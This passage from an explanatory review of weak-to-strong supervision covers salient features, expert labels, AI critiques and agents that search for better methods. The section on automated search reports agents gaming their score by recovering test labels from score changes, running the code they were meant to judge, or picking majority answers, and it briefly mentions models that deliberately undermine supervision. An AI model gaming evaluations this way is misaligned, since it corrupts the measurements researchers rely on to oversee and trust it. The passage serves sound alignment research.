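The failures on political statements show how serious this problem can be. Political leaning is a coherent pattern, so the learner can predict labels based on it from one another, just as it can with true and false labels. *Three Concrete Challenges* attributes these failures to salience, or how prominent a feature is in the model. It found that every method became less accurate when the data contained a highly salient feature unrelated to truth.

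The result depends on which features are most prominent in the learner's representation of a problem, so a difference in kind between learner and supervisor can help or hurt. If conservation of energy is more prominent than ramps, elicitation may recover the expert's categories. If the most prominent features are ones that no person uses, the search may find a pattern that people did not want and would struggle to recognise. A few labels could help choose between patterns, but only if they include cases where the patterns give different answers.

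### Expert labels and AI critiques

Expert labels can correct any type of mistake, but they are expensive. As earlier sections described, eye specialists' grades helped tune a neural network, and a modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose among supervisors. Another result from Li and Cai concerns when weak supervisors stop being worth using.

Suppose a developer has n correct labels with noise variance σ². Let D be the effective number of features needed to describe the truth, and d the number of supervisors minus one. Let R be the average squared error that remains, beyond what the learner cannot express anyway, after the developer combines the supervisors in the best possible way. In Li and Cai's model, combining weak supervisors beats using the correct labels alone until n reaches about

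σ² × (D − d)/R

With σ² = 1, D = 500, five supervisors and R = 0.2, the formula gives about 2,480 expert labels. If the supervisors share a larger mistake and R rises to 2, the number falls to about 248. The formula applies to an idealised statistical model, and nobody can observe R directly, but the formula shows that the more error supervisors share, the fewer expert labels are needed to replace them.

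The choice of cases matters as well as their number, because random samples contain few rare problems. An expert could instead write problems in which surface features conflict with the right principle, as the physics researchers did for their card-sorting experiments. This proposal is an inference from those studies, and writing such problems requires someone who already suspects where the supervisor goes wrong.

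AI critiques could alert raters to problems they would not have suspected. Ansh proposes letting a rater ask the model to criticise both of its answers before choosing between them and stating a level of confidence. The developer would then train only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss. From a critique, the code reviewer might learn that one password checker takes longer when more characters match, and how an intruder could use this. The reviewer's confidence would then be more informative, because the reviewer would know what to consider.

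For errors of depth, Ansh suggests having a person divide a task into parts, give the parts to a weaker model, and train the stronger learner to imitate the combined result. Ansh also proposes adding noise to the labels to discourage simple imitation, although Burns and colleagues found that noise alone did not improve accuracy.

Training the learner to write critiques for its supervisor gave a disappointing early result in one experiment. While preparing the automated search described below, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned this method and three other existing ones on a set of chat preferences, and none of the four did well. But the supervisor was a language model with half a billion parameters, which may have been too weak to use a good critique. Ansh points out that methods of this kind need a supervisor that can follow basic instructions, so the result is weak evidence about human reviewers.

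A critic can also leave out the same distinction that the reviewer leaves out, or persuade the reviewer of something false. Ansh treats models that deliberately undermine their supervision as a separate case, and says it is unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on them.

### AI agents that search for better methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

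Many of the agents' methods combine ideas from this section. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches inside the learner for a pattern that gives consistent answers when the order of two responses is swapped. The pattern does not show which response is better, so the method uses the supervisor's labels to decide which way to read it. It then gives more weight to examples where the pattern and the labels agree. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles Dawid and Skene's method, but starts from the learner's predictions and lets the supervisor's error rate vary from one example to another. Both can correct a systematic error when the learner already leans towards the right answer.

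Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of the methods on new tasks. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in judging code, where human-tuned methods achieved about half as much. The other achieved 0.75 in mathematics but made the learner worse at judging code. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, it relied on the learner's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

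One method brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. The team found that the untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, and suspects that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped. This single attempt does not rule out success at that scale.

The agents also depended on correct answers. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, receive a PGR score each time, and keep whatever worked on the test questions. Some agents worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. The researchers disqualified the shortcuts they detected, and the results on new tasks show that the best method worked beyond one dataset.

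A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on unfamiliar data and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and could outperform ideas that 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing. These gains transferred better, but people could already describe and measure each failure, whereas the code reviewer could not have given the agents a test for timing leaks.

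### What the supervisor cannot provide

Every method here needs something beyond the supervisor's labels.

| Method | What it needs | Mistakes it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | A learner that already leans towards the right answer | Those that the learner also makes |
| Intermediate models | Models that each correct some mistakes | Those that every model copies |
| Unsupervised fine-tuning | Task data that bring out the right features | Those based on other prominent features |
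| Consistency checks | Changes to a question that should not affect the answer | Those that survive every change |
| Trust functions | Correct answers to similar questions and a readable sign of error | Those missing from the source data |
| Easy cases | A reliable way to tell which cases the supervisor gets right | Confident misreadings |
| Elicitation without labels | A learner in which truth is the most prominent pattern | Those that form a more prominent pattern |
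| Expert labels | An expert and a good choice of cases | Those on cases the expert never sees |
| AI critiques | A critic that draws the missing distinction and a judge who can check it | Those that the critic omits |
| Automated search | A score based on correct answers | Those that the score ignores |

A supervisor that makes an error of depth often needs more of an ability it already has, so a larger model or a shorter problem can help. Correcting an error of representation requires someone or something else to draw the distinction that the supervisor misses. A pretrained learner may draw it, and the confidence loss or elicitation can then get the learner to use it, but the supervisor cannot directly check whether this has happened.

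Developers also need correct answers to decide which method to use. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks for the final tests. For subjects without an answer key, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing training methods on research problems that were solved after the model's training cutoff. Developers can then use the solutions to check whether a method that worked where supervision was easier also works on these problems.
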